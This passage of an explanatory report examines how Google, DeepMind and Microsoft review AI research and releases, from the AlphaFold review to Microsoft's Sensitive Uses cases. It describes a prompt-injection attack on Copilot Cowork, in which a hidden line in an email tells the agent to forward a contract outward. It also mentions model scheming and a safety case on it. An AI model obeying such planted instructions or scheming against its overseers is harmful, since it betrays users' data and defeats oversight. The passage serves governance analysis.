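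Clearer rules would help scientists who do not know whom to ask. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would also need more input from lawyers and product teams. This gave more influence to the people with the most to lose from a critical paper. Neither Reuters nor Simonite reported any new right for authors to appeal or to learn who had objected.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

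In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report was based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo covered strategically important papers on generative AI.

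Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

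The edits that Reuters described in 2020 mostly dealt with criticism and legal trouble, whereas the later embargo was meant to stop competitors from copying useful methods. A company that pays for research has an ordinary commercial reason to do this, and delay can sometimes benefit the public too. If a paper describes a way to make a chatbot leak private data, waiting a few months gives the chatbot's developer time to fix the flaw. That reason does not apply to a paper that simply finds Google's model weaker than a competitor's.

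DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks careers through public information. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the summer of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. Their figures cannot show how much of the change was due to the rules rather than to other causes that current and former staff described, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and the push to turn research into products.

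### Whom the reviews protected

The reported edits protected Google much more clearly than they protected the public. The public is no safer when a paper on recommendation systems omits YouTube's name, or when a paper describing an attack says "risks" instead of "dangers". Correcting a legal term can help both, because it makes the paper more accurate and helps Google avoid an unnecessary lawsuit. The paper on leaked training data kept its main warning, so the lawyers did not hide the problem from the public entirely.

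These cases became public because employees were angry enough to talk to reporters, so they are probably not typical. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Google clearly did not suppress the whole subject, but the total does not show how many of those papers reviewers had softened before publication.

Drafts and reviewers' comments would settle much of this. Dean's explanation would look much stronger if Google also sent back papers that flattered its products but left out important research, and would look like a pretext if only critical papers had to meet this standard. The useful evidence about an embargo is what the company did during it. The company was protecting users if its team spent six months repairing a security flaw, but protecting sales if the team left the flaw alone until a competing product had launched.

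In April 2021, several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. With such a disclosure, readers of the recommendation paper would have known that a manager had asked for a positive tone. These disclosures would appear only in published papers, so Google would also have to report how many papers it had refused or delayed, and why.

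## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, evaluates the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. It also advises the teams doing the most important work, according to the lab's *Responsibility & Safety* web page.

### From committee to council

DeepMind called its earlier reviewers the Institutional Review Committee (IRC), a name much like that of universities' institutional review boards. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee that met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, engineers, ethicists, policy staff, and specialists in safety and security. They could suggest that a team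 change its work, slow it down, or consult outsiders.

The committee worked from DeepMind's Operating Principles, which the lab had written to suit a research company. Like Google's AI Principles before 2025, they listed work that the lab would not pursue, including weapons. Unless the Operating Principles still apply, the RSC's reviewers no longer have such a list, though they may have other promises to cite. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), slides from the lab's head of product policy dated September 2024, mentions pledges against using the lab's technology for lethal autonomous weapons.

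DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google AI lab, in 2023. That June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim was still describing an internal review committee with members from many disciplines, in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). By April 2024, the lab had the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts.

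In March 2026 the lab's website listed two chairs for the council, Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Ibrahim's job also covers business operations and growth. A chair that senior can get answers from any team and enforce a delay, but Ibrahim also has to care whether the lab's products come out on time.

### The review of AlphaFold

The best-documented review is the IRC's work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Biologists use these shapes to study diseases and design drugs, and finding one by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing AlphaFold for CASP, a biennial assessment in which researchers predict structures that scientists have only just determined by experiment. The lab realised that AlphaFold might do very well and began to consider what to release and to whom.

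DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the relevant subjects, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. It first asked them whether AlphaFold could lead to deliberate or accidental harm. They advised that AlphaFold would not make it much easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain, but that DeepMind should evaluate later advances carefully. Many of them argued strongly for free and widespread access.

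TIME described a related danger in 2022. Researchers at a drug discovery company had found that small changes to their software would make it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. AlphaFold instead predicts the shape of a protein that the user supplies, so a would-be poisoner would still have to know which protein to make and how to make it. This supports the experts' advice about AlphaFold and their warning about later systems, which might handle more of these steps.

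The specialists also discussed wrong predictions, which can waste months of laboratory work if a biologist trusts them. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. A low score can itself be useful because, as TNW explained, it often means that the protein has no fixed shape. Keeping these predictions is the clearest case of the review changing what DeepMind released.

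Another concern was that free access would mostly help scientists who were already well funded. Neglected tropical diseases, for example, mainly affect poorer countries and often attract less research funding. The experts urged DeepMind to give practical help to people working in underfunded areas. The lab formed closer partnerships with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, and with a centre developing enzymes that break down plastic.

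The IRC then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* along with the code, and EMBL-EBI, a European public research institute, hosted a free database of predictions. The database began with every protein in the human body and grew to more than 200 million structures by 2022. Its pages showed which parts of each prediction were reliable.

DeepMind did well to consult outside experts before releasing code it could not take back, to change its plans on their advice, and to publish an account of that advice. But nobody seems to have wanted to stop the project. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that the assessment had found that the benefits "far outweigh any risks". Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not name the experts or say whether any of them opposed the release. They knew of no misuse by September 2022, but someone misusing a free database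 would have no reason to tell DeepMind.

AlphaFold was also a scientific tool that DeepMind gave away. Gemini competes with ChatGPT for users and customers, so a delay costs much more. The committee's endorsement of AlphaFold is therefore weak evidence of how its successor would treat a Gemini model that was late and had failed a safety test.

### Can the council refuse to release a model?

Google DeepMind's descriptions of the council's role in model launches have varied. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, has the strongest wording, stating that the council reviews the evidence on a model's performance before a launch "to make release decisions". This presumably means the council can decide against a release.

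A year later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described the council's role in weaker terms. According to the paper, the council looks at early ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and gives the developers feedback. When the model is ready, the council reviews the test results and "informs release decisions", so someone else may make them.

In February 2026 Google's *Progress Report* (2026) named a different body, DeepMind's "Launch Review forum", which reviews new models and "approves model releases". The forum might include RSC members, or it might have taken over the decision that the Imagen report attributed to the RSC. The lab may never have changed its rules. Different people wrote these documents for different purposes and may not have chosen each verb carefully.

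The evidence that the council could veto a launch comes mostly from a few words about Imagen, an image generator. If that wording is accurate, the council could refuse a launch in 2024, perhaps subject to an appeal to executives. The Gemini wording implies that it could only advise, and the website also describes "advising and partnering with" teams. None of these passages mentions a refusal or explains what happens if the council and the lab's leaders disagree.

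The evidence that reaches the council is better protected than the council's authority. For Gemini 2.5, people outside the development team ran the final safety tests on data withheld from the developers, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. When a model has new capabilities or performs much better than the last one, outside groups, including subject experts and a government body, also test it.

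### The AGI Safety Council and the Frontier Safety Framework

A second group, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. The RSC, by contrast, considers ethics and safety across the lab's work. Both councils can ask for safety research, which is useful when reviewers suspect a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

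The lab's full-time responsibility staff support this work. In 2024 Google DeepMind advertised a job, *AGI Safety Manager*, on its Responsible Development and Innovation team. The duties included managing the operation of the AGI Safety Council. Google also has an AGI Futures Council with a different role. Senior managers and members of Alphabet's board sit on it and make recommendations about long-term questions.

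Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets out the rules for extreme risks. These rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

For most of these dangers, the lab defines a Critical Capability Level, the minimum capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. For some of them, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark less severe but still significant risks.

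Suppose a new Gemini model is becoming good at cyberattacks. The lab sets an alert threshold below the critical level, as a margin of safety, and tests the model before its first external release. If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and plan a response, with outside experts if needed. They can move the threshold if they find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. If the model has reached the critical level, the lab adds safeguards and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

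Someone then has to accept or reject that argument. Most of the framework's rules for accepting risk begin with "we assess", without specifying who at the lab "we" refers to. One footnote is slightly more specific, saying that the lab may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This applies even to a model that has reached a critical level, provided there is a safety case.

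ConductAtlas's summary of the framework describes a stricter rule for wide releases, which requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case first. Version 2.0, from February 2025, listed the RSC and the AGI Safety Council as examples of bodies that could approve the lab's response to an alert. A council that has to approve a plan can also reject it, so this is stronger evidence of a power to refuse than the Imagen report. But the two councils were only examples, and Google could send a particular case to a different body.

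The reviewers also have a lot of room for judgement. When they decide whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, they may consider which models other companies have already released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google's model probably adds little risk under the framework. That is reasonable for a single launch, since a criminal could use the other model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

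Security has a similar exception. The framework recommends a level of protection against theft for each kind of dangerous model, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the lab has raised this level for three kinds. Reviewers can still accept a lower level if it matches what other developers use for similar models. They can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outweigh the risks.

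For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on how people use a model only when it releases the model outside the company. If a model is very good at AI research, the company also requires these safeguards for high-risk uses inside Google, because that danger does not depend on outside customers.

The framework has become more explicit since its first version, from May 2024, which offered "a spectrum of mitigation options", as recorded in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The next version recommended security levels, and version 3.0, from September 2025, required reviewers to determine explicitly whether a risk was acceptable. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement,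 with little external accountability.

### The reorganisation of 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as the lab's chief executive. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few direct reports, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, who co-wrote the AlphaFold account, took over running the lab day to day as a senior vice president.

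Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and oversees Gemini's development, the lab's advanced research and the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. When he took over, Google had missed its planned June release of its flagship Gemini model, and investors worried that the company was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Any launch dispute that reaches the head of the lab now goes to someone who is also responsible for the app that needs the model.

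Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who worked on responsible AI would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* listed access as another worry.

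The move might make the team more independent in one respect, because it would no longer work for the person in charge of Gemini. But global affairs argues Google's case to governments, so it may not welcome a finding that Google's newest model is dangerous, especially while a law is under discussion. Google made a similar choice in 2022, when it moved its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance office.

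Early access to a model may matter more than the reporting line, because testers who can use the model during training can find problems while they are still easy to fix. If they first see it a week before launch, they can do little except ask for a delay. King said the team would keep its headcount and computing resources. Large-scale testing needs both, but neither guarantees that developers will share a model early or listen to the results.

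The team that was transferred is separate from the RSC. Its staff work on responsibility full time, while the council is a panel of senior people who meet to review the lab's work. Moving the team does not by itself change the council's members or powers, but it could weaken the council if staff in global affairs learn about new models later and have less to tell its members. It is unclear whether Ibrahim and King still chair the council after the reorganisation.

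### What outsiders see

Outsiders mostly learn about the RSC from a few sentences in technical reports, which describe its role but not its advice on the model. For Imagen 3, the lab prepared internal model cards with its main safety and performance results and used them to help decide what to tell the public, so the published card contains only part of the internal record.

Google has not always published its public model cards on time. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 as an experimental release but did not publish a model card until April, so early users had to decide whether to try the model without one. That August, a group of UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its international safety commitments. Google said that it was keeping them. The company had earlier described Bard as an experiment too, when it released the chatbot over its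 reviewers' objections.

Google published more about Gemini 3, releasing both a model card and a report on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access, and Google obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Readers can check much of Google's reasoning, which they could not do if the company had said only that a council had reviewed the model.

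Publishing a complete safety case lets outsiders do even more. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used it to try out a method of external review and develop recommendations. Before starting, they had the case's main claim clarified. Unlike internal reviewers, who can ask for such clarification at any time, outsiders depend on the lab's willingness to answer.

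On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public because of safety concerns and gave only limited access to it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is good evidence that Google will limit a launch for safety reasons, because the company had been under pressure for months to release a flagship model and probably lost something by restricting it. Outsiders would need to know what the RSC recommended, and whether the lab's leaders had wanted a wider release, before they could credit the council with the decision.

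## Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft set up its Sensitive Uses program in 2017 to review uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives. It covers both products for the general public and systems for a single customer, so its staff may review an office assistant or a police contract.

### The three triggers

Employees must report a planned use of AI if they can foresee a use or misuse of the system that would meet any of three criteria. Microsoft's 2026 report gives an example of each:

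- a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as a system that decides who gets priority for health care
- significant physical or psychological injury, such as a safety alert system in a factory
- limits on people's human rights, such as image recognition in public places that could restrict the right to assemble

An older, undated Microsoft training page has a narrower criterion on life opportunities, covering AI that might directly lead to the denial of an important service, such as a loan, a home or medical treatment. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide the order in which patients see a specialist. Under the older wording, the project team could argue that every patient eventually gets an appointment, so nobody is denied a service. Under the current wording, the software clearly needs a review, because a long wait can change the course of someone's life.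 The current criteria also mention misuse, so a team cannot avoid review by describing only the intended use.

Microsoft may still approve a sensitive use. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, describes a separate category of restricted uses. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's AI rules and runs the Sensitive Uses program, decides which uses are restricted and updates the list periodically. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits), Microsoft added restricted uses to match.

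Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit any use on a restricted list, so a reviewer who recognises one does not have to weigh its benefits against its harms. The same was true of Google's old exclusion of weapons. This kind of protection ends if the use is taken off the list.

### From an employee's report to the executives

The training page has the fullest account of how a case moves through the company. An employee reported the police request, which went to a Responsible AI Champ and then to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of the Aether Committee. A champ first gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, and turns to the working group only if earlier cases offer no guidance or the case needs more expertise. The hardest cases go on to the full committee and, if they are both new and high-impact, to the Senior Leadership Team.

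Later documents describe the middle steps of this process differently. In Microsoft's first annual report, from May 2024, a dedicated Sensitive Uses team confirms that a case meets the criteria, works with the product team and then sets requirements for the project. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from research, policy and engineering and know about subjects such as human rights, privacy and security. The panel seems to do the job of the older working group, though Microsoft does not say that it replaced the group.

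The 2026 report confirms that champions still work inside the product groups and that the Office of Responsible AI still advises teams on sensitive uses. But Microsoft's account of the review that year mentions neither the panel nor a final decision by senior leaders. The evidence for both steps therefore comes from an undated training page, and Microsoft may have changed them since.

The reviewers can clearly impose conditions. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. It is less certain that the reviewers can block a project. According to the training page, they have at times "advised" teams not to proceed because Microsoft could not deliver the project in a way that upheld its principles. It is unclear from the page whether a team could ignore that advice, or who would settle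 the disagreement if the case was not important enough for the Senior Leadership Team.

Executives also oversee the whole system through the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business, each accountable for making their own group follow the AI rules. The council meets quarterly to check the company's progress, so it can notice when a division keeps missing its requirements. It can hardly decide ordinary cases at those meetings, because the Sensitive Uses team receives eight or nine a week.

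Smith, Scott and the vice presidents have enough authority to make a product group comply, but they also run the groups whose products the reviewers might delay. The reporting rule gives the reviewers more independence than the council does. Any employee who notices a sensitive use must report it, so a case can reach the reviewers even if the project's managers don't want to report it. Microsoft also has an anonymous channel for concerns, and in the year to June 2026 it updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI.

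### The wider review of generative AI

Microsoft reviews generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, even when their use isn't sensitive. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs only this general review, while one that advises people about their medication also needs a Sensitive Uses review. A model that scores loan applicants but generates no content needs only a Sensitive Uses review. The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI was a separate body.

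The general review checks whether a team has followed the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, published a revised one in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. The team must identify, measure and reduce its product's risks. Specialists from outside the team then review the results and can ask for more work before the launch. According to the 2024 report, when the specialists find a gap, they work through it with the product team and its leaders until they "agree on" what to do next, which suggests that they negotiate rather than veto.

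In the year to June 2026 Microsoft rebuilt the Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. It now has core requirements for every AI model, platform or application, and extra requirements for particular situations. For example, an AI companion that remembers its users and chats with them over many months must not pretend to be human and must discourage emotional dependence, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft can change the rules for companions without rewriting the rest.

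For example, Microsoft reviewed MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The developers first tested the model without safety filters, and it produced some harmful images. They added filters for requests and for finished pictures, then tested again with their own data and a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, they found that the model sometimes drew children when users hadn't mentioned any, such as in response to a request for people jumping on a trampoline. They made the filter stricter, even though it would now also block some harmless pictures. Assessment teams looked at the results at each release checkpoint.

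Some safeguards depend on people outside Microsoft. In tests with voice recordings, Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that other developers can download, guessed sensitive facts about the speaker, such as personality or country of origin, 27% of the time. An instruction telling the model not to make such guesses cut the figure to 0.4%. But developers have to include that instruction in the systems they build around the model, so a reviewer who approves the model based on the lower figure is relying on them to do so.

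### Sorting cases by questionnaire

Microsoft receives about 48 generative AI cases a week, and some involve little more than replacing the model behind an existing product with a newer one.

The short questionnaire that sorts products by risk has only factual questions, which helps people who know their product but aren't experts in AI risk. For example, an engineer may not know whether a feature counts as high-risk under Microsoft's rules, but does know whether it can send an email without asking the user.

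Microsoft used such a questionnaire to prepare for the EU's AI Act. It surveyed its engineering teams to find products that might involve a practice the Act bans. Experts read the answers and contacted teams when something was unclear or needed changing. Microsoft then kept the questions in its internal workflow tool so that teams with new products would have to consider them too.

A team can still give a wrong answer, either by mistake or because it knows which answers lead to less work. An answer can also become wrong later, for example if a writing assistant is low-risk when its team fills in the form but gains access to medical records two months before launch. Microsoft gives no error rate for the sorting. It could estimate one by having specialists recheck a random sample of the cases the software marked low-risk, then publish how many should have had a closer review.

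### Facial recognition for the police

The refusals that Microsoft has described most clearly concern facial recognition. In April 2019 Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had turned down a law enforcement agency in California, Claims Journal reported. The agency wanted the technology in its officers' cars and body cameras so that they could compare the face of everyone they pulled over with a database of suspects.

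Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities more often than other people, because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white people and men. Small differences in accuracy matter when officers scan everyone they stop. If the software makes a false match once in 1,000 scans for one group and once in 100 for another, officers who scan 5,000 innocent people from each would wrongly suspect about five people from the first group and 50 from the second.

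Smith said that Microsoft had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House rated as not free. He thought it would have suppressed freedom of assembly there. Microsoft did agree to supply the technology to an American prison, because it would be used in a limited environment and could make the prison safer. Prison staff know who the inmates are, so the software only has to tell a fixed group of people apart. A mistake can still hurt someone, but staff can check a match against the prison's records.

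Smith's account resembles the case on Microsoft's training page, in which reviewers declined to support traffic stops but allowed a trial inside a prison. The two may describe the same events, although on the training page a single agency asked for everything, while Smith spoke of the police agency and the prison separately. Smith also said that Microsoft rejected the request, whereas on the training page the customer gave up the idea after Microsoft explained the problems.

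If the customer gave up, we don't know what Microsoft would have done had the customer insisted. If Smith or another executive made the decision, it is evidence of the company's willingness to lose a sale, not of the reviewers' power. The article does not mention the Sensitive Uses program. Microsoft's spokesman would not name the customers, so reporters could not ask them for their account.

Smith also had a reason to talk about the refusals, since examples of Microsoft giving up business made his call to regulate facial recognition more convincing. He warned that without regulation, companies would enter a "race to the bottom". The refusals are still meaningful, because Microsoft had not ruled out selling to the police and could have taken the money.

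Microsoft later built part of this decision into the product. By 2025, only approved customers could use its facial recognition service, and government agencies had to meet strict criteria first. Requiring approval also covers customers who would otherwise buy the service without talking to a salesperson who might report the case.

### Smart Impression

Smart Impression, a tool for radiologists, is the clearest published example of reviewers setting conditions. After studying a scan, a radiologist writes detailed findings and then an "impression", a short summary that other doctors use to decide on treatment. Smart Impression drafts the summary from the findings, which saves time.

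The main danger was a draft summary that did not match the radiologist's findings. If the radiologist had noted a growth in the left lung and the draft put it in the right lung, or left it out, a doctor who read only the summary could treat the patient wrongly. Before each release, the product team ran automated tests and had practising radiologists check for such errors.

Microsoft lists four safeguards that the team added to meet the reviewers' requirements:

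- The tool is off by default, and the radiologist has to ask for a draft.
- The radiologist must review the draft and sign it off before it can enter the patient's record.
- Radiologists can report problems from within the tool.
- Customers get a document explaining what the tool can and cannot do.

The radiologist's sign-off is the strongest of these safeguards because the software keeps a draft out of the record until the radiologist approves it. A warning label works only if a busy doctor reads it. The document for customers is weaker, since a hospital manager may never pass it on to the people who use the tool.

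Microsoft first gave Smart Impression to more than 100 American radiologists, who used it for 40,000 reports. The company interviewed them in two rounds, visited three sites and adjusted the model. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

These figures show that radiologists found the drafts useful, but not how many drafts were correct. A tired radiologist may approve a draft that omits a small growth, and that approval would count as a success. Microsoft says its reviews of medical tools often look at how to prevent overreliance. The company could measure overreliance by adding known errors to test drafts and counting how many the radiologists caught. It published no such result for Smart Impression, so the effect of the most important condition is unknown.

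Reviews do not always make a product more restrictive. The team behind Microsoft's Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, sent the project to the Sensitive Uses program early in development. An ordinary chatbot would hide offensive messages or malicious code, but analysts need to see them to do their job, so the product shows them on request. The review was valuable in this case because it fitted the safeguards to the analysts' work. A standard filter would have made the product nominally safer but much less useful.

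### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on its own. If it misunderstands a request, it may send the wrong attachment to a customer, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer that the user can ignore.

The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack the company's products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks. One was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI will read. For example, an attacker could send an email containing a line that tells Cowork to forward the user's latest contract to an outside address. If the user then asks Cowork to summarise the morning's messages, it may treat that line as part of the task.

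Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, so the user has a chance to notice the strange email. It can use only the files and functions the user already has access to, and it warns the user when it detects a possible hidden instruction. It also refuses to assess individual employees' performance or profile people by characteristics such as race.

As an exception to the approval rule, Cowork does not need to ask again if the user gave permission in the original instructions. That makes sense for a request like "send this to Maria", where a second question would only be a nuisance. It is riskier for "answer all my emails", because that permission covers messages the user has not yet seen, and one of them could come from the attacker. Microsoft does not explain how broad a permission Cowork will accept.

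The people who built Cowork also ran the custom tests of how well it resisted these attacks. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no numbers and does not say what it compared Cowork with. The Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, helped choose the risks, but Microsoft does not say whether the team repeated the tests on the finished product.

Microsoft released Cowork to customers in an early-access program in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. A staged release lets a company fix problems while few people are exposed to them. For Smart Impression, Microsoft said which safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the product team had already planned. It does not say this for Cowork, so an outsider cannot tell whether the review changed the product or approved what was already there.

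### What the case numbers can and cannot show

Microsoft's annual reports use different periods, but most of the gaps between them can be filled with subtraction.

| Period | Sensitive Uses submissions | Generative AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | about 600 (calculated) | not given |
| 2023 | 300 | not given |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 (calculated) | more than 1,300 in 2024 |
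| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | nearly 2,500 |
| Total since 2019 | more than 1,900 | not given |

The table's calculated figures start from the 2024 report, which gave a total of over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Microsoft did not give the closing date of that count, which is assumed here to be the end of 2023. This leaves about 600 for the previous four years, or 150 a year. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, so about 1,000 cases had arrived in two and a half years. Subtracting the 450 from the latest year leaves about 550 for the previous 18 months, or roughly 370 a year.

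Rounding makes that rate uncertain. "Over 900" could mean 901 or 999, and the other figures are equally imprecise, so the true rate could be from about 270 to 430 cases a year. The long-term rise is still clear, because the latest year had about 1.5 times as many cases as 2023 and three times the early average.

Reviews of generative AI grew faster, by about 90% between 2024 and the year to June 2026. Some of this growth reflects how Microsoft counts cases, since putting a newer model into an old product can create another case. Adding the two columns would count some projects twice, because the 77% of Sensitive Uses cases that involved generative AI in 2024 may appear in both.

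Custom systems for customers made up nearly 30% of the latest year's Sensitive Uses cases, or about 135. Of these, nearly 21% (about 28 cases) were in health care and life sciences and 10% (about 14) were in financial services. Microsoft does not name the industries behind the other 90 or so. Some could be for police forces or armies, where the human rights criterion matters most, but the published figures don't show whether any were.

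The chapters on release decisions in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports do not give the number of refusals, the number of times executives overruled reviewers, or the hours staff spent on reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often reviewers refuse a case or how long they spend on a typical one. Microsoft's responsible AI community had more than 400 people at the end of 2023, but many of them do other work, so that figure cannot be used to estimate the time spent per case.

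The refusal rate could be low even if the reviews were rigorous, because teams may drop bad ideas before submitting them or change a project until the reviewers are satisfied. Counts of withdrawn projects and major changes would help distinguish these cases from reviewers habitually approving everything. All the products that Microsoft chose as case studies for those chapters reached customers, so readers learn only how a project passes review.

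### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit had used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to analyse the contents of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on a large scale. Microsoft opened an inquiry. That September it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, according to SendTech Times' *Microsoft Human Rights Review Puts Cloud and AI Contracts Under Pre-Contract Scrutiny*, a brief summary of the company's statements.

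Analysing a population's phone calls would plainly meet the human rights criterion, which explicitly included privacy in an older version of Microsoft's rules. But somebody at Microsoft would have had to know about the analysis for it to be reviewed. In the police case, the agency needed Microsoft's help and told the company what it wanted to build. A customer who rents storage and ready-made AI services can build the system alone, and may have good reason not to explain it to Microsoft.

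The Sensitive Uses criteria apply to AI, so they can also miss sales of storage. A ministry that rents space for a large number of files has not bought an AI system, even if it later uses AI to search them, so a salesperson could follow the reporting rule exactly and see nothing to report. Google's Project Nimbus contract raised a similar problem.

Reviewers could still have recognised the customer as risky before the sale. A defence ministry with responsibilities in a conflict zone might foreseeably use cloud services for surveillance, and Microsoft's criteria cover foreseeable misuse. Reviewers could have asked what the ministry planned to store, written a ban on mass surveillance into the contract, or refused to provide speech and translation tools. Refusal would have been the most reliable option, but Microsoft would also have lost any harmless work for the same ministry, such as payroll.

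Questions and contract terms would have depended on the ministry's honesty. The ministry could have given a vague answer on grounds of secrecy, or described its plans truthfully and changed them a year later. So a review before the sale would probably have identified the danger but not the actual use. To find that, Microsoft would have needed to look again after the sale, for instance when the customer's storage grew suddenly or the customer added a speech-to-text service.

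Reviewing a customer's use again could weaken the customer's trust. Hospitals, banks and governments trust a cloud company partly because it does not read their files. Microsoft could, without opening any files, watch for changes in the amount and type of computing a customer buys, but such changes often have innocent causes. It would then have to ask the customer about the change, and decide what to do if the customer refused to answer.

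In 2026, after finishing the inquiry, Microsoft said it would strengthen its reviews of contracts related to national security before signing them and check more closely during the contracts, especially in conflict zones. It also promised to review its policies on acceptable use and national security regularly, give employees more guidance on what customers may do, and encourage them to report concerns, anonymously if they wished.

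Microsoft also said it would review how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This may be one of the more useful steps, because employees with a government clearance may know exactly what a customer is doing on a secret project, but secrecy rules could prevent them from telling a reviewer at headquarters. Microsoft would need a reviewer with the same clearance, or a rule against taking on work that nobody independent of the sale can examine. SendTech Times does not say whether the company plans either.

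The inquiry showed that Microsoft can act against a powerful customer after a sale. Disabling a subscription stops the service at once, while refusing a sale works only if reviewers correctly predict what the customer will do. But Microsoft began the inquiry after allegations had become public, not because its own reviewers had raised an alarm. The new checks will have worked if Microsoft finds the next such case before a newspaper does, and outsiders will know that only if the company tells them.

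## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

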